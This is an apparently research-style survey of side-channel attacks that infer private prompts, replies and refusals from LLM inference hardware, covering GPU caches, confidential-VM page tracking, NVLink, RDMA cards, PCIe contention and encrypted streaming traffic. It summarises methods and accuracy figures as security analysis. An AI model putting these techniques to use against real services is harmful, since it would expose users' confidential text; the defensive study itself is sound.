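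*SPARLEAK* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attack on GPU memory use does not always need shared weights or a profiling tool. The paper studied sparse attention, in which the model saves time by reading only the parts of the KV cache that seem most relevant to the current token. The attacker runs a program on the same GPU and times reads of its own memory, which slow down when the model's reads push the attacker's entries out of a shared cache or the TLB. On average, the attack inferred attributes of the user's query, such as an illness or a company name, with 90.9% accuracy and recovered 87.3% of reply tokens. Profiling through the service instead of on a private copy of the model lowered these averages by at most about 1.5 percentage points.

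This attack assumes that every request begins with the same public text, so the attacker knows which pages of the KV cache to watch. The attacker also chooses each reply token from a limited list drawn from the profiling texts, which is easier than choosing from the whole vocabulary.

### Timing a power-saving unit

*GATEBLEED* describes an attack that identifies an expert by how much work it does. Recent Intel server processors contain a unit for multiplying matrices, called AMX. To save power, the processor turns this unit off in stages when it has been idle for a while. A multiplication takes about 50 clock cycles when the unit is fully on and about 20,000 when it starts from the deepest stage. An attacker on the same core can time one multiplication to infer how recently the victim used the unit.

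The attack told two experts apart with 100% accuracy only when their depths differed by at least eight layers. Accuracy fell as the experts became more alike.

| Difference in layers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 8 or more | 100% |
| 6 | 96% |
| 4 | 82% |
| 3 | 69% |
| 2 | 46% |

Guessing between two experts would be right 50% of the time, so the attack no longer worked at a difference of two layers. In models like Mixtral, whose experts are all the same size, the timing of the unit might therefore reveal that an expert ran, but not which one. The method could matter more for the unusual designs *GATEBLEED* cites, where experts differ in size or the number of experts varies from token to token. Even there, a choice between two experts gives one bit, far less than an attacker needs to identify a token.

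### Recovering text from a confidential virtual machine

The most complete recovery of text came from a model without experts. Jo and colleagues attacked a version of PowerInfer, which skips neurons that a token does not activate. They ran it in a confidential virtual machine protected by Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX). The attacker is the operator, or someone who has taken over the operator's software. The attacker has a copy of the model's weights but cannot send requests to the model.

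The host machine cannot read the virtual machine's memory, but it manages that memory. It can make a page temporarily unavailable and then detect when the virtual machine tries to read it. A page holds 4 KB, and one neuron's weights take up 6 or 8 KB in the models tested, so the host can usually find a page that belongs to a single neuron. If the virtual machine reads that page, the neuron was active.

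The host uses disk reads to find out which memory page holds which neuron. The virtual machine loads the model from a disk that the host provides, so the host can see which part of the model file the virtual machine requests and then watch which pages it fills. These disk reads are traffic between devices, but they only help the attacker locate the weights, and the information about the text comes from the memory pages.

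Every page that the host watches interrupts the virtual machine. Watching all the neurons in the first layer slowed the models by 33% to 114%. Jo and colleagues therefore chose up to 100 neurons that together distinguish tokens best, which cut the slowdown to 3.7–7.2%. For Gemma-7b, interruptions per token fell from about 12,300 to 82.

So few neurons can be enough because each one gives a yes-or-no answer about the token. Fifteen answers can distinguish at most 2^15 = 32,768 tokens, just above the 32,000 in the smallest vocabularies tested. In practice an attacker needs more, because most neurons are not active for exactly half of all tokens. A neuron that is active for a fraction p of tokens gives

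H(p) = −p log2 p − (1 − p) log2(1 − p)

bits per token, which is 1 bit if p is 0.5 but only about 0.11 bits if p is 0.015. The average neuron in OPT-6.7b, the sparsest model in the study, is active for about 1.5% of tokens. OPT-6.7b needed at least 80 neurons for nearly perfect recovery, while about 30 were enough for the other models.

The attacker rebuilds the text from the beginning. At each position, the attacker uses the model to rank the possible next tokens by their probability given the text recovered so far, then picks the most probable token that would activate the same neurons the attacker observed. The software processes a prompt's tokens one at a time within the first layer, so the attacker gets a separate pattern for each token and can recover prompts as well as replies. In the attacks by Ding and colleagues, prefill revealed only sums over the prompt.

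Jo and colleagues measured accuracy with BLEU, a score that compares two texts by the short sequences they have in common. In its usual form,

BLEU = b × (p1 × p2 × p3 × p4)^(1/4),

where p_n is the share of n-token sequences in the rebuilt text that also occur in the original, and b is 1 unless the rebuilt text is shorter than the original, in which case it is lower. A perfect copy scores 1. If two widely separated tokens are wrong in a text of 100, the four shares are 98%, 96%, 94% and 92%, and BLEU is about 0.95.

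With 100 neurons, the attacker recovered nearly all of the text. BLEU was above 0.95 for all five models and all five datasets, which included medical texts, court cases and private prompts. The remaining errors could still matter, as in the reply attack by Ding and colleagues. In an example with only 40 neurons, the date "19 April 1984" became "19 April 2001" while the rest of the text was correct.

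Private fine-tuning did not protect the text. When Jo and colleagues adapted the models with extra weights unknown to the attacker, the attack still recovered text with a BLEU score of at least 0.98 from four of the five models, using 200 neurons. For OPT-6.7b, the score was 0.91 with 400 neurons.

Unlike an ordinary PowerInfer installation, the system ran entirely on the CPU, and Jo and colleagues turned off the part that predicts which neurons will be active. Llama-2-7b and Gemma-7b do not naturally leave many neurons inactive, so the researchers made the software ignore the weakest half of each layer's activations. They also assumed that each user has a separate virtual machine, so users did not share a batch.

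In a further test, they assumed that the most active half of each layer's neurons ran on a GPU, where the attacker couldn't observe them. Three models still gave a BLEU of 1 with only 50 neurons. Nemotron-3-8B reached 0.90 with 400, but OPT-6.7b reached only 0.03. In OPT-6.7b, the most active neurons are also the ones that best distinguish tokens, so moving them to the GPU removed most of the useful signal. How much an operator could learn from a system split between a CPU and a GPU therefore depends heavily on the model.

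The same technique might also work on MoE models whose experts run in the memory of a confidential virtual machine. One expert fills thousands of pages, so the host would need to watch only one page per expert. Jo and colleagues did not test this.

### From memory use to traffic between devices

These experiments strengthen the premise that a model's expert choices reveal private text. The GPU attack by Ding and colleagues recovered 82.5% of reply tokens despite systematic errors, such as confusing neighbouring experts. Nuriyev and Kulp did not test errors of this kind. An observer of expert-parallel traffic would have similar trouble telling apart experts that share a GPU.

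The results from Jo and colleagues carry over less well. Their attacker could pick the 100 most useful of the thousands of neurons in a layer. A layer of an MoE model reveals only which few experts it chose, and one layer's choices may reveal little about the token, as with the DNA model. An observer of the traffic would not see anything as detailed as the neuron patterns unless a system moved individual neurons' weights between devices when it needed them.

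The experiments provide much less support for the premise that an outsider can observe the traffic. The successful attacks identified which weights the model had used because weights have fixed locations in memory. Traffic gives similar information in DeepSeek's decode layout, where each GPU holds one expert, but only to an observer who can see where each vector goes. An observer who can only count expert fetches does not learn which experts were fetched.

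The page method also requires less precise timing, because the attacker needs to check the experts only once per token, after the model has finished all 26 layers. DeepSeek-V2-Lite took about 90 milliseconds per token in the researchers' profiling runs. An attacker who measures contention would have to separate DeepSeek-V3's 58 dispatches per token as they happen, and each can last well under a millisecond. Performance counters would make this easier, but only if the attacker could read them often enough.

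In the attacks on experts and neurons, each program or virtual machine served one user's request at a time, and the attacker shared a core, a GPU or a host with it. Expert parallelism, by contrast, is most useful for large services that process thousands of tokens at once, and a company that spreads one model over 320 GPUs has little reason to let strangers run programs on them. The systems whose traffic depends most directly on expert choices may therefore be the hardest for these attackers to reach.

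The operator of a confidential virtual machine controls the host whatever the size of the service. If the CPU runs the experts, the memory pages it reads would probably reveal more to the operator than the traffic between devices. Jo and colleagues point out that running the whole model on GPUs might defeat the page attack. However, an operator could still see data moving between those GPUs if the links were exposed.

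Ding and colleagues suggest that spreading experts over several devices could weaken their attacks, but warn that communication between the devices might then become a side channel. They tested only models on a single device and left systems with several GPUs, or with a CPU and a GPU working together, to future work.

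## Observing the links between GPUs and between servers

Researchers have measured traffic between devices from outside for several years. They have used NVLink connections and network cards to send hidden messages, recognise programs and detect memory accesses. None appears to have recovered from a link which experts a model chose.

### Timing a shared link and reading its counters

A spy can observe an NVLink connection either by timing its own transfers or by reading performance counters. *Beyond the Bridge* (Zhang, Nazaraliyev and colleagues, 2024) timed transfers between two V100 GPUs, using a receiver program that repeatedly copied 256 bytes from one to the other. A copy took about 28,000 clock cycles when the link was idle and about 68,000 when another program was moving 1.25 MB across it. Nearly all of the 28,000 cycles must be the fixed time needed to start a copy, since 256 bytes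 cross the link almost instantly. The spy can therefore tell when the link is busy, and perhaps roughly how busy.

Performance counters give a more direct measurement, because a program can read the running total twice and subtract. *NVBleed* found that the counters labelled "total" include the traffic of other users' programs. A spy can read them without sending any data, so the victim's transfers do not slow down.

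### Recognising programs by their traffic

The earliest attack between GPUs in one server used NVLink only to reach the victim GPU's cache. *Spy in the GPU-box* (Dutta, Naghibijouybari and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated it on an NVIDIA DGX-1, a server with eight P100 GPUs. Each GPU caches recently used data from its own memory, even when another GPU requested that data over NVLink. The spy ran on one GPU and reserved some memory on the victim's. It filled part of the victim GPU's cache with its own data, waited, and then timed reads of that data. A slow read meant that the victim's program had pushed the spy's data out of the cache.

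Dutta and colleagues used this method to identify which application was running on the other GPU and to count the neurons in one layer of a small neural network. When used as a covert channel, the cache carried 3.95 MB per second with an error rate of 1.3%. The signal came from the victim's memory use, as in the attacks by Ding and colleagues, not from traffic between the victim's own GPUs.

The 2024 version of *Beyond the Bridge* reported a covert channel over the link between GPUs that carried 45.5 kilobits per second, about 700 times less than a cache-based channel, with an error rate of 3.2%. The 2025 conference version gives 33 kilobits per second. In another experiment, a spy program timed its own transfers while each of four molecular-dynamics programs ran. The four timing traces looked clearly different, but the 2024 version did not test whether a classifier could tell them apart.

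*NVBleed* tested attacks on the links between GPUs in 2025, using a DGX-1 with P100 GPUs and a Google Cloud machine with eight V100s. Its covert channel, which used contention on the links, carried 70.6 kilobits per second with an error rate of 4.8%. In its first side-channel attack, a spy in the same virtual machine read the links' counters and identified which of 18 scientific and deep-learning applications was running, with an F1 score of up to 97.8%.

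F1 combines two ways of being right. Precision is the share of the classifier's positive answers that are correct, and recall is the share of the true cases that it finds. Then

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose 60 recordings come from one application. If the classifier labels 50 recordings as that application, 45 of them correctly, its precision is 90%, its recall is 75% and its F1 is about 82%. With several applications, researchers usually average the F1 scores.

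The second attack identified which 3D character a victim was rendering in Blender, a graphics program, with an F1 above 91%. F1 was still above 88% when the researchers repeated the attack on Google Cloud with the spy and the victim in different virtual machines. Virtual machines normally separate cloud customers from each other, so this is the strongest published evidence that an outsider can observe NVLink traffic.

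### From a program to a prompt

All three studies used GPUs that NVIDIA introduced in 2016 and 2017, and none recorded a language model answering different prompts. The Blender attack comes closest, because the program stayed the same and only its input changed. But the spy chose from a fixed set of characters, which can differ greatly in how much data they need. Two prompts to the same MoE model produce much more similar traffic. DeepSeek-V3, for example, makes 58 dispatches and 58 combines in every pass, and only their sizes vary with the text.

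The speed of the covert channels gives a rough idea of how often a spy could take timing measurements during those exchanges. At 70.6 kilobits per second, one bit takes 14 microseconds. In Triton Distributed's benchmark, a dispatch on eight H800 GPUs takes about 76 microseconds, enough time for about five such measurements. With 128 tokens per GPU and eight experts per token, each GPU would send each of the others an average of 128 vectors, or 0.9 MB at one byte per number. The sender in *Beyond the Bridge* used a transfer of similar size to signal a 1, so a spy might detect that a dispatch was under way. But if one token needed a different expert, the amount sent to a GPU would change by only 7 KB, or less than 1%.

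Newer links would be harder to observe because they would carry the same data in less time. The P100 in the DGX-1 has 160 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth, counting both directions. NVIDIA's figure for its eight-GPU Rubin server works out to 3.6 TB/s per GPU, so the same data would occupy the link for about a twentieth of the time.

Counters can show exact amounts, but each reading covers everything since the one before. An attacker who read a counter ten times during a DeepSeek-V3 pass would get ten sums, each mixing the traffic of about six layers. Nuriyev and Kulp's decoder needed each layer's choices separately.

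How much a link counter reveals also depends on how the server connects its GPUs. In a DGX-1, a link joins one pair of GPUs, so its counter measures the traffic between them, which is one pair of entries in the traffic matrix. In newer servers, every GPU connects to NVLink switches and all its traffic leaves through the same ports. A counter on those ports shows only the total a GPU sends or receives, not which GPU is at the other end. In the earlier example in which tokens A and B swapped experts, GPU 2 received three vectors both before and after the swap, so this counter could not distinguish the two cases. A counter on a direct link from GPU 1 to GPU 2 could, because it would register two vectors in one case and one in the other.

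Nobody appears to have published either kind of test on a server with NVLink switches. The nearest work on recent hardware is *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026), which studied NVIDIA's Grace Hopper, a CPU and a GPU joined by a version of NVLink. The paper's signal comes from how the system moves memory pages between the two processors, not from traffic on the link.

The literature also lacks a method for extracting expert choices from side-channel measurements. Nuriyev and Kulp deliberately left this step out, and for that reason they describe their work as mainly theoretical. Their decoder needs a complete list of the chosen experts, while the NVLink attacks identify only an application or a character.

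### Who shares a link

A timing attack works only if the spy can send data over the link, which normally means using the GPUs at both ends. In *Beyond the Bridge*, the spy reserved memory on both GPUs. A scheduler that gives each GPU to one user at a time would prevent this. Large models also leave a spy little GPU memory to reserve, because their weights and KV cache can fill most of it.

A company that runs a large MoE model with expert parallelism usually needs whole servers. DeepSeek's layout uses four servers for prefill and 40 for decode. If one company rents or owns all of them, only its own programs use their NVLink connections, so no co-tenant can time a transfer or read a counter. NVIDIA made a similar point in its reply to Nazaraliyev and colleagues, saying that untrusted tenants do not share NVLink.

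The Google Cloud result in *NVBleed* is an exception to that rule, at least for the hardware and drivers of the time. Cloud providers also sell virtual machines with only some of a physical server's GPUs, and may rent the rest to another customer. That customer would have to rely on the counters, which a later driver can restrict.

Racks with 72 connected GPUs raise the same question on a larger scale. An operator can divide such a rack into partitions so that GPUs in one partition cannot reach the memory of GPUs in another over NVLink, but the partitions may still send data through the same switches. If a switch can carry the traffic of all its ports at full speed, customers in different partitions should barely slow each other down, and timing would reveal little. There appear to be no published measurements of whether any counter mixes the traffic of different partitions.

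The published attacks fit shared research clusters best. Dutta and colleagues assume a server on which several users who do not trust each other run programs at the same time, each with an ordinary account. A laboratory might run an open MoE model on four of a server's GPUs while a stranger's job uses the other four. The model's users would probably send few requests at once, so each text would be mixed with fewer others than in a large public service. On such clusters, the administrator installs the driver and can therefore restrict the counters for everyone.

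### Timing channels in network cards

Expert parallelism across servers sends vectors through network cards, usually by RDMA. To give another machine direct access to memory, a card needs details of the connection, the permissions for the memory region and the physical address of each page. It keeps recently used entries for this information in its own small memory and fetches the others from the host's memory over PCIe. Tsai and Zhang (2019), in *A Double-Edged Sword*, measured a clear difference in delay between requests whose entries were on the card and those whose entries were not.

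In *Pythia*, a conference paper from the same year, Tsai, Payer and Zhang used this difference to build an attack. The victim and the attacker use separate machines, and both can read data that a third machine makes available. The attacker reads many other addresses until the third machine's card has discarded its entry for the page of interest. After a pause, the attacker reads that page and times the reply. A fast reply means the victim has used the page in the meantime, so the card has its address again. One round took as little as 57 microseconds. When the victim used the page half the time, the attacker guessed correctly 97% of the time.

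The attack suits a database whose customers can all read the same records, but it is a poor fit for a model server because the attacker has to read the page that the victim used. Anyone with permission to read the buffers in which GPUs receive each other's vectors could copy the vectors directly. Tsai and colleagues note a possible variant in which the attacker fills the card with entries for its own memory and later checks which ones are gone. That would need no access to the victim's memory, but at 57 microseconds per round the attacker could make only about one observation during a dispatch as short as the one in Triton Distributed's benchmark.

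Some weaknesses in RDMA would let an attacker read memory directly, without a side channel. Tsai and Zhang found that three generations of widely used RDMA cards generated memory-protection keys in a predictable order. An attacker who guessed both a key and an address could read or overwrite the memory region.

*Bankrupt Covert Channel* (Ustiugov, Petrov and colleagues, 2020) describes how two cooperating programs can communicate through a third machine on which each has its own private memory. Main memory consists of hundreds of banks, and each bank can deliver only about 10 gigabits per second, far less than an RDMA network can carry. To signal a 1, the sender directs a burst of reads at a single bank. The receiver times its own reads from the same bank, which take longer when they queue behind the sender's. The channel carried 74 kilobits per second on CloudLab, a public cloud for researchers.

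The same experiments suggest that a model's ordinary traffic would be barely detectable through this channel. Memory-intensive programs on the third machine did not disturb the covert messages, because the CPU spreads normal accesses evenly over the banks. Vectors arriving from other GPUs would presumably be spread in the same way, and with GPUDirect RDMA they would bypass the host's memory. Other network traffic cut the channel's rate from 114 to 67 kilobits per second in the researchers' cluster, because the sender needed larger bursts to stand out from the noise. But even with the link about 70% busy, the slowest 1% of round trips took only 1.2 microseconds longer than on an idle network. Such steady delays help two programs that are trying to communicate, but they give a spy little to measure when the victim isn't cooperating.

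However, network cards isolate their users poorly. *Noisy Neighbor* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2025) tested NVIDIA's BlueField-3, a current card that can be divided into several virtual cards, one for each customer's container (an isolated environment for running programs). When an attacking container opened more connections and flooded them with small requests, the victim's bandwidth fell from 26.6 to 1.6 gigabits per second. With three victims on the card, each lost more than 90% of its bandwidth. *MTRDMA* (2026) reports a loss of 94.5% in a similar attack, and reduces it to 0.08% by limiting how many connections and memory regions each customer can create.

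Both papers are about availability, and neither tries to learn anything about the victim. They still bear on privacy, because customers who can slow each other down share a resource whose use one of them might measure. However, the papers measured how much an attacker slows a victim, and a side channel depends on how much the victim slows the attacker. An attacker who floods the card on purpose can slow a victim down a lot, but a model's normal traffic might slow a spy's requests much less. The limits in *MTRDMA* apply when a customer creates a connection, not to the transfers that follow, so a spy within the limits could still time its own requests.

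### What a wiretap or a switch operator would see

Someone who records packets on the network can read each packet's destination and size directly, without relying on contention. If each GPU sends through its own network card, the addresses identify the GPUs that sent and received a message. If the software doesn't pad messages and a vector takes 7,168 bytes, a message with 21,504 bytes of data contains three vectors. The pauses between exchanges would help the observer separate one layer from the next.

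How much of the traffic matrix an observer can learn from the links between servers depends on the layout. In DeepSeek's prefill layout, a 1,000-token prompt puts about 250 tokens on each of four servers. If the router's choices were evenly spread, about 225 of those 250 tokens would need at least one expert on any given other server, so each pair of servers would exchange about 1.6 MB in each direction. Chance alone would change the number of vectors sent by about five, or 2%. An observer who timed transfers would probably miss such a difference, but one who counted packets would see it exactly. Neither would learn which experts the tokens used inside each server, because the GPUs there pass the vectors on over NVLink.

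Decode reveals much more, because each GPU holds a single expert. The network would carry all traffic except that between GPUs in the same server, which make up about 2% of GPU pairs. The operator of all the switches would therefore see almost the whole traffic matrix for every layer, while a tap on a single cable would show only what one GPU sends and receives. But even the operator would see each GPU's tokens mixed together, and no published decoder works from such mixtures.

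An observer in this position may not need the sizes. RDMA did not encrypt its traffic when Tsai and colleagues wrote, and they excluded attackers who can see packets from their study because such attackers could read the addresses and values directly. Rothenberger, Taranov and colleagues concluded in *ReDMArk* that the security mechanisms of InfiniBand-type networks are insufficient against both attackers inside the network and those on connected machines. But recording another customer's packets takes administrator rights on one of the machines or an intrusion into the network, and Tsai and colleagues regard cloud data centres as well defended against both.

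Tapping NVLink would require physical access to the server. According to a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, data on NVLink is unencrypted in one of NVIDIA's confidential-computing modes, but the equipment to decode it may be hard to get because NVLink is proprietary.

### Hosts that run part of the model

Some systems split a model between computers that belong to different people, so that volunteers or small companies can run a model too large for any one of them. Each participant receives the tokens' vectors because its share of the computation needs them, so it does not have to infer anything from the size or timing of the traffic. Encrypting the connection does not hide the vectors from a participant, because it has to decrypt them to use them.

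In *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks*, Luo, Yu and Xiao (2025) measured what such a host can learn. The host runs some of the model's middle layers, follows the protocol, and keeps the vectors that arrive. It can also send its own prompts through the system to see which vectors they produce. The attack works because a vector depends much more on its own token than on the tokens before it. When the researchers replaced "dog" with "cat" in a short sentence, the vector at that position changed far more than the vectors after it. Vectors for the same token therefore form clusters, and a classifier can learn which cluster belongs to which token.

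The tests covered hosts with three levels of knowledge, on models including Llama-3.2 and Phi-3.5. A host that could send unlimited prompts recovered more than 90% of the text, whether or not its practice texts resembled the victim's. A host with a limited number of prompts and no practice texts usually recovered more than 50%. Vectors from the early layers revealed more than those from later ones.

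The same danger applies when a model's experts run on other people's computers. *Federated Attention* (Deng, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) describes expert parallelism as worse for privacy than splitting a model by layers, because the router needs the complete input and the tokens then go directly to the experts' hosts. Each host receives only some of the vectors in each layer, but this offers little protection. If four hosts shared the experts evenly and each token needed eight experts, one host would miss about 10% of the tokens in a single layer. If the choices in different layers were independent, it would miss only 1% of the tokens in both of any two layers.

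### Eavesdropping on the reply

Encrypted traffic between a chatbot and its user also has a side channel. Services usually stream a reply, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as the model produces it. TLS, the encryption that protects web traffic, adds a nearly constant number of bytes to each message, so the size of an encrypted message reveals the length of the text inside. An internet provider, or someone on the same Wi-Fi network, can record these sizes and the time between messages. The attack would work equally well however the service spread the model over its hardware, even if the model ran on one GPU.

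In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested 28 models from commercial providers. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each one 100 times, along with 11,716 unrelated questions. A classifier then tried to recognise the money-laundering question from the encrypted reply. For 17 models, the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages precision over all levels of recall, was above 98%. Google's Gemini models scored between 82% and 84%, and Amazon's Nova models between 71% and 78%.

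The researchers also estimated how the classifier would perform if only one conversation in 10,000 were about the chosen topic. For 17 models, it could find at least 5% of those conversations, and usually 20% or more, with a projected precision of 100%. This projection is fragile because each test contained only about 2,340 unrelated questions, judging by the reported figures. A precision of 100% means that the classifier raised no false alarms among them, and a single one would have reduced the projected precision at 20% recall to about 4.5%.

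McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences on GPT-4o mini, one of the most exposed models. Adding random text to each message lowered the attack's score from 97.5% to 92.9%, and sending five tokens at a time or mixing in fake packets had similar effects. Grouping tokens worked much better for most of the other models they tested. OpenAI and Microsoft have since added random-length text to their streamed replies.

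Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, collected 60,000 interactions by sending 60 prompts to each of ten models 100 times. Using packet sizes, directions and timing, a classifier identified the model with 97.7% accuracy. It identified which of six kinds of prompt the user sent, such as a mathematics problem or a request for code, with 76.7% accuracy, compared with 17% for guessing. The researchers also recorded groups of AI agents working together, and identified which of ten kinds of task a group was doing with up to 90.7% accuracy.

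The researchers ran these open models on their own server, and the classifier always chose from a list that contained the right answer. A real eavesdropper would face prompts of every kind and would first have to work out where each exchange began and ended. The researchers assumed the attacker could already separate the exchanges.

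## Observing CPU-GPU transfers through shared host hardware

Two customers who share no NVLink connection or network card may still share the path between their GPUs and the host. That path includes the PCIe links, the memory controller and the driver software. Researchers first used it to copy models and recognise web pages. In late 2026, two groups used it to monitor language models as they generated replies.

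### Reading and timing the PCIe link

The most complete theft of a neural network over PCIe required physical access to the machine. *Hermes Attack* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) considers a company that sells devices with a private neural network inside, and a customer who copies the network to avoid the yearly licence fee. The customer installs a protocol analyser, which records every PCIe packet, between the CPU and the GPU. The link is unencrypted, so the recording contains the network's weights and the commands the GPU runs on them.

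Most of the work was interpreting the recording. Processing one image produced millions of packets, of which only 1% to 2% were useful, and many arrived out of order. Zhu and colleagues first recorded networks they already knew, to learn which type of layer each GPU program runs. They could then rebuild an unknown network in 5 to 17 minutes from the traffic for a single image. They did this with three image-recognition networks on three NVIDIA GPUs, and the copies were exactly as accurate as the originals on 10,000 test images.

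This attack reads the data itself, so it is not a side channel. A similar tap on a server running a language model would presumably also record the prompt's tokens on their way to the GPU.

Timing a PCIe link reveals much less but does not require physical access. Some servers connect several devices to the CPU through a PCIe switch, and one device's packets wait when another's fill the shared link. *Invisible Probe* (Tan, Wan and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated an attack on a server whose GPU and RDMA network card shared a switch. From another machine, the attacker repeatedly read small amounts of the server's memory through the network card and timed each read. The reads took longer when the victim's GPU was moving data.

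The delays revealed when a remote-desktop user pressed a key. In a text of 480 characters, the attack detected every keystroke and raised five false alarms. The gaps between keystrokes also helped identify the words. When a volunteer typed words made from ten common letters, the attack's top ten guesses from a 1,000-word dictionary included the right word 67% of the time. The attack also identified which of 100 web pages the victim opened with 96.3% accuracy, and which of ten machine-learning models the GPU was training with 100% accuracy. Tan and colleagues also tried to infer a model's layers, but could not tell where one layer ended and the next began.

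In *LockedDown* (2022), Side, Yao and Zhang objected that a GPU usually has its own link to the CPU, so a network card would not compete with it. They instead measured contention on that dedicated link, using a spy program that runs on the same GPU as the victim's program. The spy repeatedly copies blocks of data from host memory to the GPU and times each copy. The data has to be in pinned memory, because copies from pinned memory filled 77% of the link, while copies from ordinary memory filled only about 30%, too little to detect other traffic.

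The spy identified the web page a user had opened with up to 95.2% accuracy, and with up to 90.6% accuracy when the user browsed through Tor, a network that hides which sites its users visit. Side and colleagues also built a covert channel between virtual machines that shared one GPU, at up to 90 kilobits per second. In *Veiled Pathways*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reported four more sources of leakage outside the GPU's computing cores, in an area that includes its links to the host and to other GPUs.

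### Timing host memory from another GPU

The attack by Song and colleagues works even when the attacker and victim share neither a GPU nor a PCIe switch. The attacker's program reserves a block of pinned host memory and reads it from its own GPU. Each read returns the location of the next, so the GPU cannot start a read until the previous one finishes. The program times the reads with the GPU's clock. A read took roughly 0.85 microseconds on an idle workstation or server, and longer when a victim on another GPU was writing to host memory through the same memory controller.

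Song and colleagues tested the attack on three machines with recent NVIDIA GPUs: a workstation with two GPUs, a server with two processors and six GPUs, and a rented server with four GPUs. The attack worked when the attacker and the victim ran as separate processes, in separate containers or as separate operating system users. They did not test it across virtual machines.

The covert channel's receiver decoded 512 random bits without an error at 20 bits per second, but about 9% of the bits were wrong at 100 bits per second. The NVLink channel in *NVBleed* was about 3,500 times faster than the error-free setting. Because the CPU-GPU channel needs 50 milliseconds per bit even when the sender cooperates, it is unlikely to reveal fine detail about an ordinary victim.

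### Why the delay follows the footprint

Each GPU's IOMMU, the unit that translates its memory addresses, keeps recent translations in a small cache. If a translation is missing, the IOMMU looks it up by reading several levels of tables in host memory (a page-table walk). These extra reads use the same memory controller as the attacker's reads.

This would explain why the delay depends on the footprint, the number of distinct pages that the victim's transfer touches. A victim writing 4 GB per second in 4 KB pages makes about a million page visits per second. The IOMMU finds most translations in its cache if the victim keeps reusing a small buffer, but most visits could require a page-table walk if the victim spreads the same amount of data over a large buffer.

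Song and colleagues tested this by keeping the victim's speed at 4 GB per second and changing only its footprint. Transfers with a large footprint slowed the attacker's reads by about 80 nanoseconds compared with small ones. The AUROC was 1.000 in each of five runs, meaning that reads during large-footprint transfers were consistently slower than reads during small ones. The delay grew with the footprint up to about 24 MiB and then levelled off. The researchers summarise the pattern as

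signal ≈ k × bandwidth × f(footprint),

where k is a constant and f rises from near zero to a plateau. The formula is only approximate. At a footprint of 128 MiB, each extra GB per second added 3.8 nanoseconds, which would account for only about 15 of the 80 nanoseconds at 4 GB per second.

When the researchers switched address translation off, the difference between a large transfer and an idle victim disappeared (AUROC 0.57, a change of −0.5 nanoseconds). When they switched it back on, the AUROC returned to 1.00 and the delay to 70 nanoseconds. This supports the page-walk explanation, but the researchers did not observe page walks directly, and switching translation off may change the transfers in other ways. They could run this test only on the workstation because they did not administer the other two machines.

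The evidence that the delay arises at the memory controller is stronger. The server has a memory controller for each of its two processors. A victim slowed the attacker's reads by 336 nanoseconds when both used the same controller and by 0.3 nanoseconds when they used different ones. The results were almost the same when the attacker moved to the other processor. On the workstation, a CPU program also slowed the GPU's reads once the program's data no longer fit in the CPU's cache and it had to use main memory, so the effect does not depend on anything inside the victim's GPU.

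The direction of the transfer matters as much as the footprint. When the GPU wrote to host memory, the delay grew to 83 nanoseconds as the footprint increased. When data moved from host memory to the GPU, the delay stayed within 3 nanoseconds of the idle level at every footprint. An offloaded language model mostly moves data from host memory to the GPU, the direction that barely affects the delay. One victim on the workstation loaded about 8 GB of weights per second from host memory and wrote back only about 1 GB per second of intermediate vectors and KV-cache data. Song and colleagues attribute the weak signal, about 6 nanoseconds on top of 872, to those writes.

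### Reply lengths and refusals

To measure the length of a reply, the attacker looks for a period in which its reads stay slower than they were shortly before. This period starts and ends with the reply, and it lasts longer for longer replies because they take more steps. The attacker learns how duration relates to length from one run of the victim program with known reply lengths, then applies this relationship to a new run without further information.

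Song and colleagues score the result with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of two lists. If there are n replies and d_i is the difference between reply i's rank by true length and its rank by estimated length, then with no ties

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d_i² / (n(n² − 1)).

For example, if an attacker ranks five replies correctly except for swapping the third and fourth, Σ d_i² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. A value of 1 means that the attacker ranked every reply correctly, but the attacker may still not know how many tokens each reply has.

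On the two-processor server, the correlation was about 0.99 for replies whose length the researchers had fixed. It ranged from 0.95 to 0.998 across five models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and it was 0.996 for a 14-billion-parameter model on SGLang, a different serving program. These figures cover only the runs in which the attacker could separate the requests, which happened in six of nine runs on the three larger models. In the other three, the attacker either missed more than half of the requests or split them into more than twice as many pieces. With only nine runs, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 90%.

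The correlation fell to between 0.71 and 0.80 when the model could end its replies before a 256-token limit. About two-thirds of those replies still reached the limit, so many had the same length. Except on Llama-3.1-8B, the attack was also no better at sorting replies into short, medium and long than a simple measure of how busy the victim was. Song and colleagues had set beating that measure as a goal in advance, and they report that the attack did not meet it.

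The attack on refusals uses the same durations. If a model declines a request in one sentence but answers others in several paragraphs, a short period suggests a refusal. The researchers report balanced accuracy,

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of refusals identified + share of answers identified).

Guessing gives 0.5 even if refusals are rare. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading in that case, because always guessing "answered" would be right 98% of the time if the model refused 2% of requests.

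The highest score was 0.955 (42 of 44 guesses correct), for a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters that refused half of the prompts. The 14-billion-parameter version scored 0.65 and 0.82 in two runs, and the third run failed because the attacker split the requests into too many pieces. Llama-3.1-8B took 90 to 120 seconds longer to answer than to refuse, yet two of its three runs failed and the third was no better than chance. Mistral-7B refused only two of 22 prompts that broke the rules and answered the rest at full length, so there were almost no refusals to detect.

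Even at its best score, the attack would produce many false alarms in ordinary use. If a model refused 2% of requests and the attacker identified 95.5% of refusals and 95.5% of answers, only about 30% of the suspected refusals would be real. Short answers would make this worse, because a one-line reply to a factual question takes about as long as a refusal.

### Where the host-memory attack failed

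Both attacks need the host's memory to be busy. On an idle server, the attacker could not detect the victim's replies. When the attacker created extra memory traffic itself, it detected all 30 periods of activity, but an operator could notice the resources this traffic uses.

The requests also have to be at least a couple of seconds apart, because the attacker could not separate the replies when the gap was one second or less. In a test of 60 requests handled two at a time, the detector found only two periods of activity. Requests to a service with many users are rarely seconds apart, so the attack is best suited to a private model that one person uses occasionally.

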